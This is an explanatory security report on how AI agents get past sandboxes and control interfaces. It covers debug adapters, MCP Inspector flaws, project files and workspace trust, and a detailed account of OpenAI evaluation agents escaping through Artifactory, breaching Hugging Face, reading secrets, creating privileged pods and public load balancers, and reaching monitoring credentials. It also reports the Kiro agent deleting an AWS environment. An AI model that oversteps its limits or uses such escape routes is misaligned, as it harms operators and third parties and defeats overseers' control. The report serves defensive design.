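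In August, Vercel began a two-week challenge with up to $1 million in rewards for ways to break out of the sandbox or defeat its filter. AIR published its finding about six weeks after the challenge was due to end. Smalley reports that the flaw appeared to be longstanding, so it probably existed during the challenge.

The flaw is a poor reason to go back to an address list in the automation tool, because finding and exploiting a bug in Vercel's filter takes more skill than changing a setting through an interface the agent already controls. But operators shouldn't rely on the filter to keep secrets inside a sandbox. Vercel's filter can add login credentials to approved requests as they leave the virtual machine, so those credentials don't need to be in the sandbox.

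## Debug adapters and the MCP Inspector

Chrome's remote debugging interface controls only the browser, but debuggers for other software can control almost anything a developer runs, from a web server to the harness of an AI agent. Code editors often connect to these debuggers through the Debug Adapter Protocol, which Microsoft developed for its editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code).

### How a debug session works

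A debugger needs an interface that shows where a program has stopped and what its variables contain. Microsoft's *What is the Debug Adapter Protocol?* explains that developers typically had to rebuild this interface for each development tool. The Debug Adapter Protocol defines a common set of messages, so an editor that understands them can work with any debugger that has an adapter. Microsoft gave the protocol its own website in 2018 to stress that it isn't specific to VS Code, according to Visual Studio Code's *New home for the Debug Adapter Protocol* (2018). GDB, a much older debugger, now supports the protocol.

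*The VS Code Debug Protocol*, an early description from Visual Studio Code, explains how a debugging session begins. The editor starts the adapter as a separate program and establishes some basics with it, such as how to write file paths. It then sends the adapter a request either to launch a new program under the debugger's control or to attach the debugger to one that is already running. Each adapter defines the details of both requests. For example, GDB's *Debugger Adapter Protocol* says that either request can specify which program to use.

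Once the session is running, the editor can send many other requests defined in Microsoft's *Debug Adapter Protocol*, including ones to pause the program, resume it and read part of its memory. The "evaluate" request has the debugger compute the value of an expression inside the program. A developer might use it to check a variable's value or multiply a price by a quantity. In many languages an expression can also call a function, so evaluating it can run new code in the program, which might delete a file or send an email.

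Adapters vary in which requests they support. The one from LLVM, an open-source compiler project, can write to a program's memory as well as read it, so a developer can test a fix without restarting the program.

### Why permission to debug is permission to run code

Anyone who can launch a debug session can usually run a program of their choice. The documentation for Theia, an open-source code editor, warns that debug configurations can launch any program, run other tasks first and pass environment variables. The launched program normally runs with the same permissions as the debug adapter.

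Attaching to a running program can give access to more, because the program may already hold something valuable. Suppose a company's accounting program has logged in to the payroll database. An attached debugger could read the database password from memory or make the program request everyone's salary. The request would look like an ordinary query from an authorized program. This is the confused deputy problem again, except that a debugger can make the program run someone else's code, whereas Hardy's compiler was running its own code when it overwrote the billing file.

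Operating systems generally prevent ordinary users from debugging programs that belong to other accounts, and many Linux systems let a debugger attach only to programs it started itself. These limits help less when a program has a built-in debugger that accepts instructions through a network port, because the operating system treats the debugger's connection like any other network connection.

### Where the adapter runs

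A debug adapter that an agent starts from its sandboxed shell inherits the sandbox's limits, and so does any program the adapter launches. But VS Code starts its adapters as child processes of the editor, which normally runs outside the agent's sandbox. If the agent can control one of these debug sessions, it can run code with the developer's permissions.

For example, suppose an operator limits an agent to one project folder and blocks its internet access, and the agent needs to debug a failing test. If the debug adapter runs outside the sandbox, an expression the agent evaluates could read the developer's private files and upload them. Running the adapter inside the sandbox puts those expressions under the same limits as the agent's shell commands.

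Developers have good reason to run the debug adapter outside the sandbox when a test needs a database or login that the sandbox blocks. They may also do so without noticing. For example, Codex runs MCP servers outside its sandbox, so a debugger that an agent reaches through one of these servers wouldn't be subject to the limits on the agent's shell.

There seems to be no public incident of an AI agent misusing a debug adapter. The risk is inferred from what the protocol permits and how models have used similar access. Claude Mythos Preview searched running processes for credentials, and the OpenAI agent with the root browser changed a post's time through a running process. Neither case is known to have involved a debug adapter. An agent with a shell usually has simpler ways to run code, so adapters are probably a minor risk unless the shell is sandboxed and the adapter isn't.

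### The MCP Inspector

The evidence is firmer for the MCP Inspector, the official tool for testing and debugging MCP servers, because its maintainers have confirmed flaws in it. A developer can use the Inspector to see which tools a server offers and try them by hand. Its client is a browser page, which sends requests to the MCP server through a proxy on the developer's machine. Many MCP servers are local programs that the proxy has to start, so the client needs a way to specify what the proxy runs.

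Before version 0.14.1, the proxy didn't check who was giving it these instructions, so anyone able to send it a request could have it run commands on the developer's machine. OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), which carries the maintainers' advisory, attributes the flaw to a lack of authentication between the client and the proxy and rates it critical, at 9.4 out of 10. The maintainers told users to upgrade to 0.14.1 immediately. GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) credits Rémy Marot, of the security company Tenable, with the discovery.

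According to heise online's *AI developer tool MCP Inspector*, a public website could send requests to the Inspector's proxy through the developer's own browser, even if the proxy accepted connections only from the same machine. Following the documentation's instruction to run the proxy only on trusted networks therefore wasn't enough. Analysts at the security company Oligo also found copies of the Inspector that were open to the internet.

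Version 0.14.1 of the MCP Inspector added a secret session token that clients must send with their requests, and a check on where each connection comes from. An unrelated website can't get the token, but an agent on the same machine might be able to find it. The same would be true of the token that some users want for Chrome.

A sandboxed agent should have more trouble finding the token, so the fix probably helps in that case. In older versions, a sandboxed agent that could connect to local ports might have been able to make the proxy start a program outside the sandbox. This is also an inference, since the advisory describes a flaw in the Inspector and doesn't report any misuse by agents.

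GitLab's *CVE-2025-58444* (2025) describes a second flaw, from September 2025, that bypassed the separation between websites and the client. An untrusted MCP server could send the Inspector a crafted URL that ran a script inside the client's page, and the script could then use the proxy to run commands on the developer's machine. Checking where connections come from does little to stop this, because the requests come from the real client. Version 0.16.6 fixed the flaw by validating URLs more strictly.

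Developers may well use the Inspector to check whether an unfamiliar server is safe, but in versions with this flaw, just connecting to a malicious server could put their machine at risk.

As of June 2026, GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Modelcontextprotocol/Inspector package* listed only these two flaws for the official tool. No public advisory seems to cover the further flaw reported in November 2026, so its severity, affected versions and fix remain unconfirmed.

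In January 2026 a flaw similar to the official Inspector's came to light in MCPJam's inspector, a separate product for MCP developers. A single request could make it install an MCP server and run code. The advisory, listed in GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Mcpjam/Inspector package*, calls this more severe than the official Inspector's flaw, which required tricking a user into clicking a malicious link.

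OSV's *MAL-2026-13414* (2026) describes a malicious package that posed as Anthropic's Inspector but had the protections against CVE-2025-49596 deliberately removed. Upgrading the real Inspector doesn't help a developer who installs the wrong package. Coding agents often install packages too, and an agent that picks one by its description could make the same mistake.

### An older flaw in Node.js

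The Inspector's designers could have learned from Node.js, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a browser. Since version 6, Node.js has included a debugger that developers can switch on when they start a program. Node.js' *March 2018 Security Releases* (2018) disclosed a flaw, CVE-2018-7160, that let a malicious website connect to this debugger. The website could then run code on the developer's machine, as with the Inspector.

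The attack used DNS rebinding, which exploits the fact that browsers identify sites by name. A site's owner decides which machine its name leads to, so a malicious site can first send the browser to its own server and then point the name at the visitor's computer. The browser still treats it as the same site, so it lets the page exchange data with whatever program answers there. If that program is a Node.js debugger, the page can control it.

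The MCP Inspector was easier to attack from a web page than a debugger is, because a single request was enough to make its proxy start a program, whereas a debugger requires messages in both directions. A browser often lets a page send a request to another site but normally stops it from reading the reply.

OSV's *CVE-2018-7160* (2018) gives the Node.js flaw a severity of 8.8 out of 10, while Red Hat's *Bug 1561979 (CVE-2018-7160)* (2018) rates it medium. Red Hat may have given more weight to the conditions for an attack, which requires a developer to have the debugger running and a malicious page open at the same time. Red Hat lists versions 6.14.0, 8.11.0 and 9.10.0 as fixed. These versions check the host name in each connection and reject names that don't belong to the local machine, much as Firefox's Remote Agent does.

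NIST, the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, classifies the flaw as an authentication bypass by spoofing. The debugger treated a connection from the same machine as coming from the developer and had no other authentication. The host name check blocks web pages but, as in Firefox, doesn't stop a local agent that can reach the port.

### Project files that other programs trust

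An agent may not need to connect to a debugger or proxy if it can leave a file for another program to act on. This was the main pattern in the July 2026 research on coding agents that also produced the Docker finding.

Cohen and colleagues found that an agent could follow its sandbox's restrictions and still affect the machine outside the sandbox. The agent wrote or changed a file in the project folder, where it had permission to write. Later, a program outside the sandbox, such as the editor, one of its extensions, or a version control tool, treated the file as trustworthy and ran something because of it.

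These programs were mostly working as designed. Editors have long used project files to determine how to build, test and check code, and these files often name a program to run. This design relies on the assumption that a person wrote the files and others reviewed them. An agent can now write them in seconds, possibly following instructions in a stranger's text that it has just read.

An agent may have permission to write only inside the project, but its authority also covers whatever other programs do with the files. In the earlier example, the agent had to send the backup daemon a request, which a sandbox could have blocked. Here the agent sends no request, and the harness records only an ordinary edit to a project file. The harmful step may come moments later or the next time the developer opens the project.

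Cohen and colleagues say that nothing usually monitors this step on a developer's machine, while an automated build system would at least have somewhere to log it. Their employer, Pillar Security, sells a product that does this monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in this claim. But the findings don't depend on that product, and the vendors accepted most of them.

The Next Web presents the pattern as a problem in four coding tools, which is a little too broad. Four of the seven findings clearly fit it, three in Cursor and one in Google's Antigravity. The Codex finding was mainly about commands that could run without approval because their names looked harmless, though some of their options made them do more. Gemini CLI appears only in the Docker finding.

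Cursor fixed all three of its file problems. OpenAI corrected the list of approved commands in Codex version 0.95.0 and paid a reward for a high-severity bug. Google accepted two findings in Antigravity, including the one about project files, but lowered their severity because they were hard to exploit. An attacker would have to deceive the developer or get them to trust a project containing hidden instructions. According to a Neowin report cited by The Next Web, Google did not patch either finding.

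These attacks do need some help from the victim, as Google says, but developers often download strangers' projects, and asking an agent to explain one is a natural first step. An agent that treats its sandbox as an obstacle, as OpenAI's agents did in the July incident, could also write such a file itself, without an outside attacker deceiving the developer.

Debug configurations are files of the same kind. They are often stored in the project folder and determine which program starts when the developer begins a debug session. None of the seven findings involved a debug configuration, but an agent that can edit one may be able to influence an adapter outside its sandbox without connecting to the adapter.

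### What workspace trust protects

Editors already have a defence against dangerous project files, though its designers were thinking of malicious downloads. Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust* describes a setting that controls whether the editor and its extensions may run a project's code without the user's explicit approval. Until the user trusts a folder, VS Code opens it in Restricted Mode, which disables or limits AI agents, the terminal, automated tasks, debugging, the project's own settings and many extensions. The user can still read and edit the files.

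VS Code blocks debugging in untrusted projects because starting a session can run programs, just as a task can. Theia does the same. Zed ignores an untrusted project's settings, tasks and debug configurations, including those written for VS Code, according to its *Worktree Trust*. So the three editors independently treat debug configurations as able to run code.

VS Code now opens new folders in Restricted Mode by default and shows a banner offering to trust them. This is safer than asking at the start, because a user who ignores the banner stays protected. But trusting a folder also trusts every folder inside it, so a developer who trusts a general "Projects" folder won't see a warning about anything they download there later. VS Code also can't stop a malicious extension from ignoring Restricted Mode.

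The larger problem for agents is that Restricted Mode does very little about files the agent writes. VS Code's agents don't run in an untrusted folder, so the user has to trust the folder before the agent can begin. Trusting it turns off Restricted Mode, so the editor will act on what the agent writes. Restricted Mode works well against a dangerous file that was in the project when it arrived, provided the user finds the file before trusting the folder.

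Restricted Mode can still help with an agent that runs outside the editor, for example in a separate terminal. A developer could let the agent finish, open the folder in Restricted Mode and review the changes before trusting the folder. This only works if the developer hasn't already trusted that folder or a parent folder.

A VS Code team member who goes by Tyriar defended the design in February 2026 after reports of attacks through malicious projects. Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* (2026) quotes Tyriar as saying that even with automatic tasks off by default, "you'd still be vulnerable if you trust the workspace". Tyriar pointed out that editors have to run project code to offer features such as testing and code completion.

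That answer is reasonable for a stranger's project, where the user can at least ask who wrote it. It is less convincing once an agent is working on the project. VS Code prompts the user to say whether they trust the project's authors, and a developer can truthfully say yes about their colleagues without having any opinion on what an agent will write later.

Cohen and colleagues recommend asking for approval whenever an agent creates or changes a file that can cause something to run outside the sandbox. They also want editors to track whether a file came from the user, the downloaded project or an agent. Both would help, but the approval rule needs a list of dangerous files, and a new extension can make a previously harmless file dangerous. Cohen and colleagues themselves criticise sandboxes that rely on lists of forbidden things, because such lists are never complete.

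Another recommendation is to apply the agent's restrictions to the helper programs too. A debug adapter that reads an agent's files would then have only the agent's access, whichever file it read. This seems the most reliable of the proposals, though it would break some debugging tasks that need wider access. Developers can get a similar effect by running the project's tools, including its debug adapters, in the same container or virtual machine as the agent, as long as that environment can't control the engine that runs it.

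## Cloud and cluster interfaces in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

A company that runs thousands of containers uses software that manages many machines at once, often on computers rented from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). The control interfaces of these systems control much more than a Docker socket does, since a single request can start a hundred machines or delete a database. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to several of these interfaces, first at Hugging Face and then inside OpenAI.

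### How cloud and cluster permissions work

Customers of a cloud provider manage their machines, storage and networks through its API, a set of requests that programs can send. Each request carries a credential that identifies the sender, and the provider checks what that sender is allowed to do.

Programs usually get their permissions through a role, which is a named set of permissions that a person or machine can take on. A photo-sharing company might create a role that can read and delete stored photos, and assign it to the machines that resize them. The cloud provider then issues those machines temporary credentials, which typically expire within hours. Temporary credentials are safer than a permanent password because a stolen copy soon stops working, but until they expire, anyone who holds a copy can often use it.

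A machine gets these credentials from its instance metadata service. Developers like this because they don't have to store passwords in their code, but the service generally answers any program on the machine that can reach it. If the photo company's resizing software has a flaw, a stranger could upload a picture that runs code on the machine. That code could request the credentials and use them to delete everyone's photos. Running the software in a container may not prevent this, because containers can often reach the metadata service unless an administrator blocks them.

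Kubernetes, widely used software for managing containers across many machines, has its own permissions. It groups the machines, called nodes, into a cluster and runs containers on them in small units called pods. People and programs send requests to the cluster's control plane, the central software that decides what runs where. A pod can have an identity, called a service account, whose token determines which requests the pod may make to the control plane. Kubernetes keeps passwords and keys in objects called Secrets.

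The most powerful standard role, cluster-admin, allows almost anything, including reading every Secret and starting a pod with a node's whole disk attached. Whoever controls such a pod comes close to controlling the node, as with a Docker container that has the host's disk attached.

### The course of the incident

The agents working on ExploitGym had no direct internet access, but they could get software packages through Artifactory, the OpenAI-hosted service they had turned into a message board. On July 8 they exploited Artifactory to reach the internet, where they looked for solutions to their tasks. They guessed that Hugging Face might have some, found credentials that its users had accidentally made public, and broke into its production systems between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI found that they ran code on 41 servers, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded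 four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21. In a September update to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI still called this the most severe activity of its kind it had identified from its models.

### What the credentials allowed at Hugging Face

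The agents got into Hugging Face through the servers that process users' datasets. The credentials they found there largely determined what they could do next.

One GPT-5.6 Sol agent obtained the temporary credentials of the node it had broken into. According to OpenAI, these let it read information about that node and its pod. Kubernetes denied the agent's requests to list more of the cluster or read the cluster's Secrets. The agent had valid credentials and was already running code inside the company's systems, so only the credentials' limited permissions stopped it.

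The cloud provider's own permissions also held. *The agent was cheating on a test*, by the security vendor Anzenna, lists which of Hugging Face's controls worked and which failed. It reports that the node's role blocked every cloud request that would have changed something, so the agent got "a map, not control". Anzenna counts the pods' access to the metadata service as a failure, because an agent that controlled one pod could use it to obtain credentials for the whole node. The narrow role limited the damage from that failure, although information about the cloud environment is still useful to an intruder.

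Other agents got much further because the dataset servers also held service account tokens. Late on July 11, an agent running the research model used one of these tokens to read a Secret belonging to a tool that Hugging Face used to manage access to its clusters. With the tool's credential, the agent could list about 54 Kubernetes destinations, and it gained what OpenAI calls administrator-equivalent but read-only access to a cluster.

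Early the next morning, one agent went beyond reading and created a privileged pod in a connected cluster, with the host's file system attached. Another created a pod in a second cluster. In less than 13 hours, the agents had gone from running code in a single pod to having administrative and host-level access across several clusters.

An access-management tool needs broad rights because it gives staff access to many clusters. Permission to read that one Secret therefore gave the dataset server the tool's rights as well.

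The agents put a lot of effort into moving into Kubernetes and the internal network. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over five days. Of these, 7,677 took place on July 11, the day the agents made this move. The count includes failed attempts, so it is a better measure of effort than of damage.

Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it closed the flaws the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the compromised nodes, replaced the affected credentials and added stricter admission controls. Admission controls intercept and check requests to a cluster before they take effect. They can, for example, reject any request for a pod with access to the host's disk, even when the request comes with a valid credential. They are much less useful against someone with full cluster-admin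 rights, who can usually change the controls.

### The load balancers in OpenAI's cloud

On July 19, agents gained similar powers in OpenAI's own research environment. They used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape an Artifactory container and become root on the node running it. They also gained cluster-admin rights in a Kubernetes cluster and started a privileged pod with access to a node's disk. They read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI stored them, using stolen cloud credentials.

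Some of those secrets were credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An intruder with such credentials might be able to interfere with the monitoring, which would break Anderson's rule that a check must be tamper-proof. OpenAI describes no attempt to do this.

The agents also used their cloud credentials to create public load balancers. A load balancer distributes network traffic among the machines behind it, and a public one accepts traffic from the internet. Companies routinely create them to put websites online, but here they potentially exposed part of the infrastructure behind OpenAI's sandboxes, which was meant to be isolated from the internet.

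Ten days earlier, on July 9, OpenAI's network controls had blocked a more direct attempt to reach the internet by an agent that had become root on the virtual machine around its sandbox. The agent then got out through Artifactory. Creating the load balancers didn't require defeating a firewall, because cloud customers can change the layout of their network through the API. The provider received a request with valid credentials and carried it out.

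A workload (a job such as a training run or an evaluation) therefore must not be able to change its own network boundary. Saltzer and Schroeder's question of who can change the access rules applies to networks as much as to files. If an operator blocks all outgoing traffic but leaves a credential for managing the network within an agent's reach, the block lasts only until the agent finds and uses the credential.

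On July 20, OpenAI added controls to prevent anyone from creating internet-facing load balancers in this environment. It is also adding independent firewalls and controls that stop workloads and compromised services from changing their network boundaries or opening new routes out. Covering services matters because the agents had escaped from a container running Artifactory, not from one of their own sandboxes.

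Agents also tried to exploit OpenAI's container infrastructure without sending it commands. Starting on July 9, one evaluation workload replaced a trusted container image, the package of files used to start a container, with its own version in Artifactory's storage. If OpenAI's infrastructure had started the agent's target from that image, it would have run the agent's code on the system the agent was trying to break into. A log of requests to the cluster would have shown only an ordinary request for a trusted image. OpenAI found no evidence that anything used the substitute. Coding agents use a similar method when they leave project files for an editor to run.

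### Three alerts

In late May, well before the intrusion, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the improvised message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that some of the early signals should have triggered a response sooner.

On June 27, OpenAI's security monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many ports to see which ones respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff still advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the day before, but responders didn't find evidence of this until July.

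OpenAI doesn't explain the advice, but the most likely reason is that ExploitGym is a hacking test, so a port sweep looked like part of an agent's task. Security staff regularly see alarming activity from such tests, and most of it is intended. But a package service shared by many other workloads was not any agent's assigned target. OpenAI now says that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents, and that it needs clearer rules on who can stop a run.

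The second alert came on July 5, after the agents' heavy use of Artifactory caused an outage. Responders found an unauthorised account and plug-ins that could run commands, both signs that someone had taken administrator control of the service. They took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw that had let the agents become administrators. The responders on June 27 had already identified the message board, but the leaders handling the incident didn't know about it or understand its significance.

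Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7, and shortly after midnight UTC on July 8 the agents had regained internet access. OpenAI had fixed the flaw it knew about but still let agents without internet access send requests to a service that had it, so the agents only needed to find another flaw in that service. OpenAI didn't remove Artifactory from these environments until after the third alert.

That alert, on July 19, was about unusual requests to the cloud's identity system from roles belonging to Artifactory, a package service with little reason to make them. It led OpenAI to uncover the whole incident, and it came from monitoring a control interface rather than from the harness or the agents' own logs.

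According to OpenAI's timeline, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, but the first steps to stop the evaluation came only at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read the 956 secrets, became root on the node and created the privileged pod.

All three alerts came on a weekend, as did much of the intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI doesn't name the timing as a cause, but it probably made matters worse. Hugging Face has since changed its own alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

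OpenAI connected the two incidents almost by accident. On July 17, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, it found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked them, which is how OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same attack.

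### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted model code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Containers share the kernel of the machine they run on, so a flaw in that kernel can let an agent escape, as one did on July 19. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent that compromises that kernel must still break out of the virtual machine.

These sandboxes have two separate layers of network controls, one at the sandbox itself and one in the cluster's infrastructure. If an agent gets past one, the other should still block it. This depends on administering the layers separately, because a single stolen credential that could change both would make the second layer almost worthless. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that the sandboxes can still reach, so that agents can't exploit them as Artifactory was exploited.

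OpenAI is extending the kind of monitoring that produced the July 19 alert. All its research environments will have a common baseline that covers identity, networking and control-plane activity. It is also adding sensors on the host machines and decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. Control-plane monitoring seems especially worthwhile because a research job should almost never create an administrator or a public load balancer, while a port sweep during a hacking test is much harder to interpret.

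OpenAI's monitoring of chains of thought did not cover the evaluations in this incident. The company says its current, expanded system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight. The June 27 alert also came two weeks before the breach and didn't prevent it.

A new rule addresses that problem more directly. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. On June 27 the staff let the run continue even though they had confirmed that the activity was real. The new rule would have required them to pause it if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe enough.

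In November 2026 OpenAI announced a faster way to carry out such decisions. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models' research workloads and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the software that runs the model checks whether a job still has permission each time the job requests more output, and blocks the request if someone has marked the job as stopped. This stops an agent because it can't continue without new output from its model. OpenAI is working to shorten the delay of up to 35 seconds, which comes from a cache of earlier permissions.

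If Control Room breaks down, or someone disables or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service is restored. This is a good choice for a check that agents might attack, because an agent that disabled it would also cut itself off. But a fault in Control Room can also halt research across the company. According to 凤凰网, it already covers all of OpenAI's frontier model research.

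Control Room has two limits. The 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automated monitor decides to stop the job, and on July 19 that took hours. Halting a model also doesn't undo what it has already set up. A pod that an agent started can keep running without the agent, so responders still need to find it and revoke its credentials. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders had to shut down six pods, remove 22 administrator accounts and disable 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages.

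### The Kiro outage at AWS

An agent can also do damage with cloud permissions someone gave it on purpose. In December 2025, part of AWS went down in an incident involving Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. The incident did not involve a break-in, and the press and Amazon disagree about its cause.

The press account comes from the Financial Times. The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* relays that a system used by customers was down for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro make certain changes. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder adds that the Financial Times relied on four people familiar with the matter. According to a copy of the Financial Times text, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, some employees also said that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them.

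Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It calls the event brief and extremely limited. The event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it.

The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but it had earlier told the newspaper that there was user error "in both instances" and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. So there probably was a second incident, and the dispute is over whether it counts as an AWS outage.

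The two accounts of the December outage can be reconciled. Amazon told the newspaper that it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", so it doesn't deny that they were, and the press account doesn't rule out a misconfigured role. The role allowed the agent to delete the environment, and the agent chose to do so. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted it too. But a person might have been less likely to consider that a reasonable way to make the change, and Amazon's statement doesn't address this.

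*13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon as saying that Kiro asks for authorization before taking any action by default, but that the staff member involved had "broader permissions". Approval prompts and cloud roles are separate checks. The harness asks the user whether the agent may act, while the cloud provider, like the Docker socket, can't distinguish an engineer from an agent using the engineer's role.

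Amazon has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems. A second engineer might well question a plan to delete a live environment, whether it came from a colleague or from Kiro. Peer review would not have helped against the agents at Hugging Face, because they never asked anyone for access. A role with fewer permissions could have helped in both cases.

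## Wrappers that give an agent fewer powers

An administrator can limit a cloud role to the permissions a job needs, but many control interfaces don't allow this. Docker describes its engine's default permissions as all-or-nothing. To give an agent only some of an interface's powers, an operator has to put another program, called a wrapper, between the agent and the interface.

### Passing on part of one's authority

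In computer science, attenuation means passing on only part of one's authority. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, explains it with three objects, which are units of a program that act by sending each other messages. Alice needs Bob to work with Carol. If Alice gives Bob a reference to Carol, Bob can use every public operation Carol has, indefinitely, including in ways that harm Alice. Alice can instead give Bob a reference to a small go-between that forwards some messages to Carol and drops the rest.

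Miller and Shapiro give the example of read-only access to a file. A program with this access holds a reference to an object that has operations for querying the file but none for changing it.

Attenuation fails if Bob has another way to reach Carol. The object-capability systems in Miller's dissertation rule this out, because an object can affect only the objects it holds references to. An ordinary laptop has no such rule, and any program running under the right account can connect to the Docker socket. A wrapper on a laptop therefore needs a sandbox that blocks the direct connection.

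How much authority a program needs also depends on how it receives its instructions. Miller compares two standard Unix commands that can both copy a file. One receives the file names and opens the files itself, so it needs the right to open any file the user might name. The other receives two files that the user's shell has already opened, so it needs no further access to the user's files. If the system gave each command only the access it needed, a bug in the second could do much less damage than a bug in the first.

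Miller and Shapiro criticise older security research for looking only at which programs may access which objects, as if every program were hostile. By that method, an agent has all of Docker's power if it can contact a wrapper that can contact Docker. Showing that the agent has less power requires examining what the wrapper's code does, which is a good reason to keep that code short.

### A test runner with twelve choices

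The most restrictive kind of wrapper is a tool with a few fixed operations. Suppose a coding agent has to rerun failing tests in a Docker container. Through Docker's raw interface, the agent chooses the container's image, the host folders it shares, its privileges and its network connections, and these choices are enough to give the agent control of the host machine.

The wrapper accepts only the name of one of the project's twelve test suites and rejects any other input from the agent. It then starts the container itself, always with the same image, a fresh copy of the project, no special privileges and no network access. After ten minutes it stops the container. It returns the results to the agent and records the request in its own log, which the agent can't change.

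The operator can examine every request in advance, since there are only twelve. The agent still has some influence, though:

- It can run code of its choice inside the container, because it can edit both the tests and the program they test.
- It can make a failing test pass by weakening the test, so somebody should review changes to the tests.
- It can slow the machine down by starting one suite after another, unless the wrapper also limits the number of runs.
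- It can try to break out of the container through a flaw in the shared kernel, as one of OpenAI's agents did in July.

The agent must also be unable to change the wrapper's code, its list of suites or the image. If the list were a file in the project folder, the agent could redefine a suite and the wrapper would run the new version.

Docker's chief operating officer uses a similar design at home. According to Docker's *17,600 Actions* (2026), one of the executive's agents works with an Arduino, a small programmable circuit board. The agent sends requests to an MCP server on the computer connected to the board. The server offers only certain operations, and the agent has no direct access to the board or the computer.

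Removing a powerful tool is safer than giving an agent both a narrow tool and a powerful one and telling it to prefer the narrow one. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tests whether models choose a lower-privilege tool when higher-privilege ones are also available. Human reviewers removed scenarios in which the weaker tool couldn't do the job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports that, across the test's 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 models chose a needlessly powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

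*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, says that besides choosing an agent's tools, operators have to limit when the agent may use a tool, which arguments it may supply, how much of the output it sees and what it may pass on to other agents. The test runner strictly limits the arguments but returns all the output, so if a test prints a password, the agent will see it.

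The main drawback of fixed operations is that somebody has to foresee them. When the project gets a thirteenth suite, the agent can't run it until the operator updates the list.

### Filtering requests to Docker

A filtering proxy is better suited to agents that need much more of Docker than a test runner offers, such as building images and starting several connected services. The proxy accepts ordinary Docker requests, forwards those that the operator's policy allows and refuses the rest.

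Docker's authorization plugins work this way. The daemon sends each request to the plugin, which approves or denies it based on its sender and contents. Restricting an agent is harder with the plugin than with the test runner because the plugin must recognise every dangerous option in a large interface, including options that Docker adds later.

The plugin must also receive the same request as the daemon. In July 2024, Docker disclosed CVE-2024-41110, a flaw that made the daemon forward certain specially crafted requests to the plugin without their bodies, which contain the details. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-41110 Detail*, the plugin might then allow a request that it would have denied had it received the body.

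Docker had fixed this flaw in version 18.09.1, in January 2019, but left the fix out of version 19.03 and later versions, so users who upgraded lost it. The omission was discovered about five years later, in April 2024.

Docker rated the likelihood of an attack as low. It says the risk to Docker Desktop is limited partly because an attacker needs access to the engine's interface, which usually requires a foothold on the machine. An agent behind a filter already has that access through the filtered connection its operator gave it, so the low rating is weak evidence about the risk from agents.

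Docker advised anyone who couldn't update immediately to avoid the plugins and let only trusted parties use the interface. That is reasonable when the users are colleagues, but an operator who doesn't trust an agent would have to remove its access to Docker.

According to Docker's advisory, a plugin might wrongly approve the request if it wasn't set to deny by default. A filter should therefore refuse any request it doesn't fully understand, including one with a missing part. The test runner mostly avoids the problem because it writes its own request to Docker instead of forwarding the agent's, so the two programs can't interpret the agent's request differently.

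Sometimes a filter doesn't run at all. Enhanced Container Isolation, Docker's stricter mode for companies, can restrict which commands a container sends through the socket. Docker reports that Docker Desktop 4.46.0 ignored the settings for this feature, and that the company fixed the problem in September 2025 (CVE-2025-10657). An administrator would not have found the problem by reviewing the settings, so a better check is to send a harmless but forbidden request after every update and confirm that the filter refuses it.

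### Credentials the agent never holds

A broker is a program that holds a credential and uses it on the agent's behalf. Docker Sandboxes, which runs agents in small virtual machines, includes one. According to Docker, the agent sees only a placeholder for a service's key. When the agent sends a request, a proxy on the host replaces the placeholder with the real key, much as Vercel's filter adds credentials to approved requests.

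To do this, the proxy has to decrypt the request, change it and encrypt it again, according to Docker's blog post *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026). The proxy can therefore read what the agent sends, and it holds all the keys, which makes it an attractive target itself.

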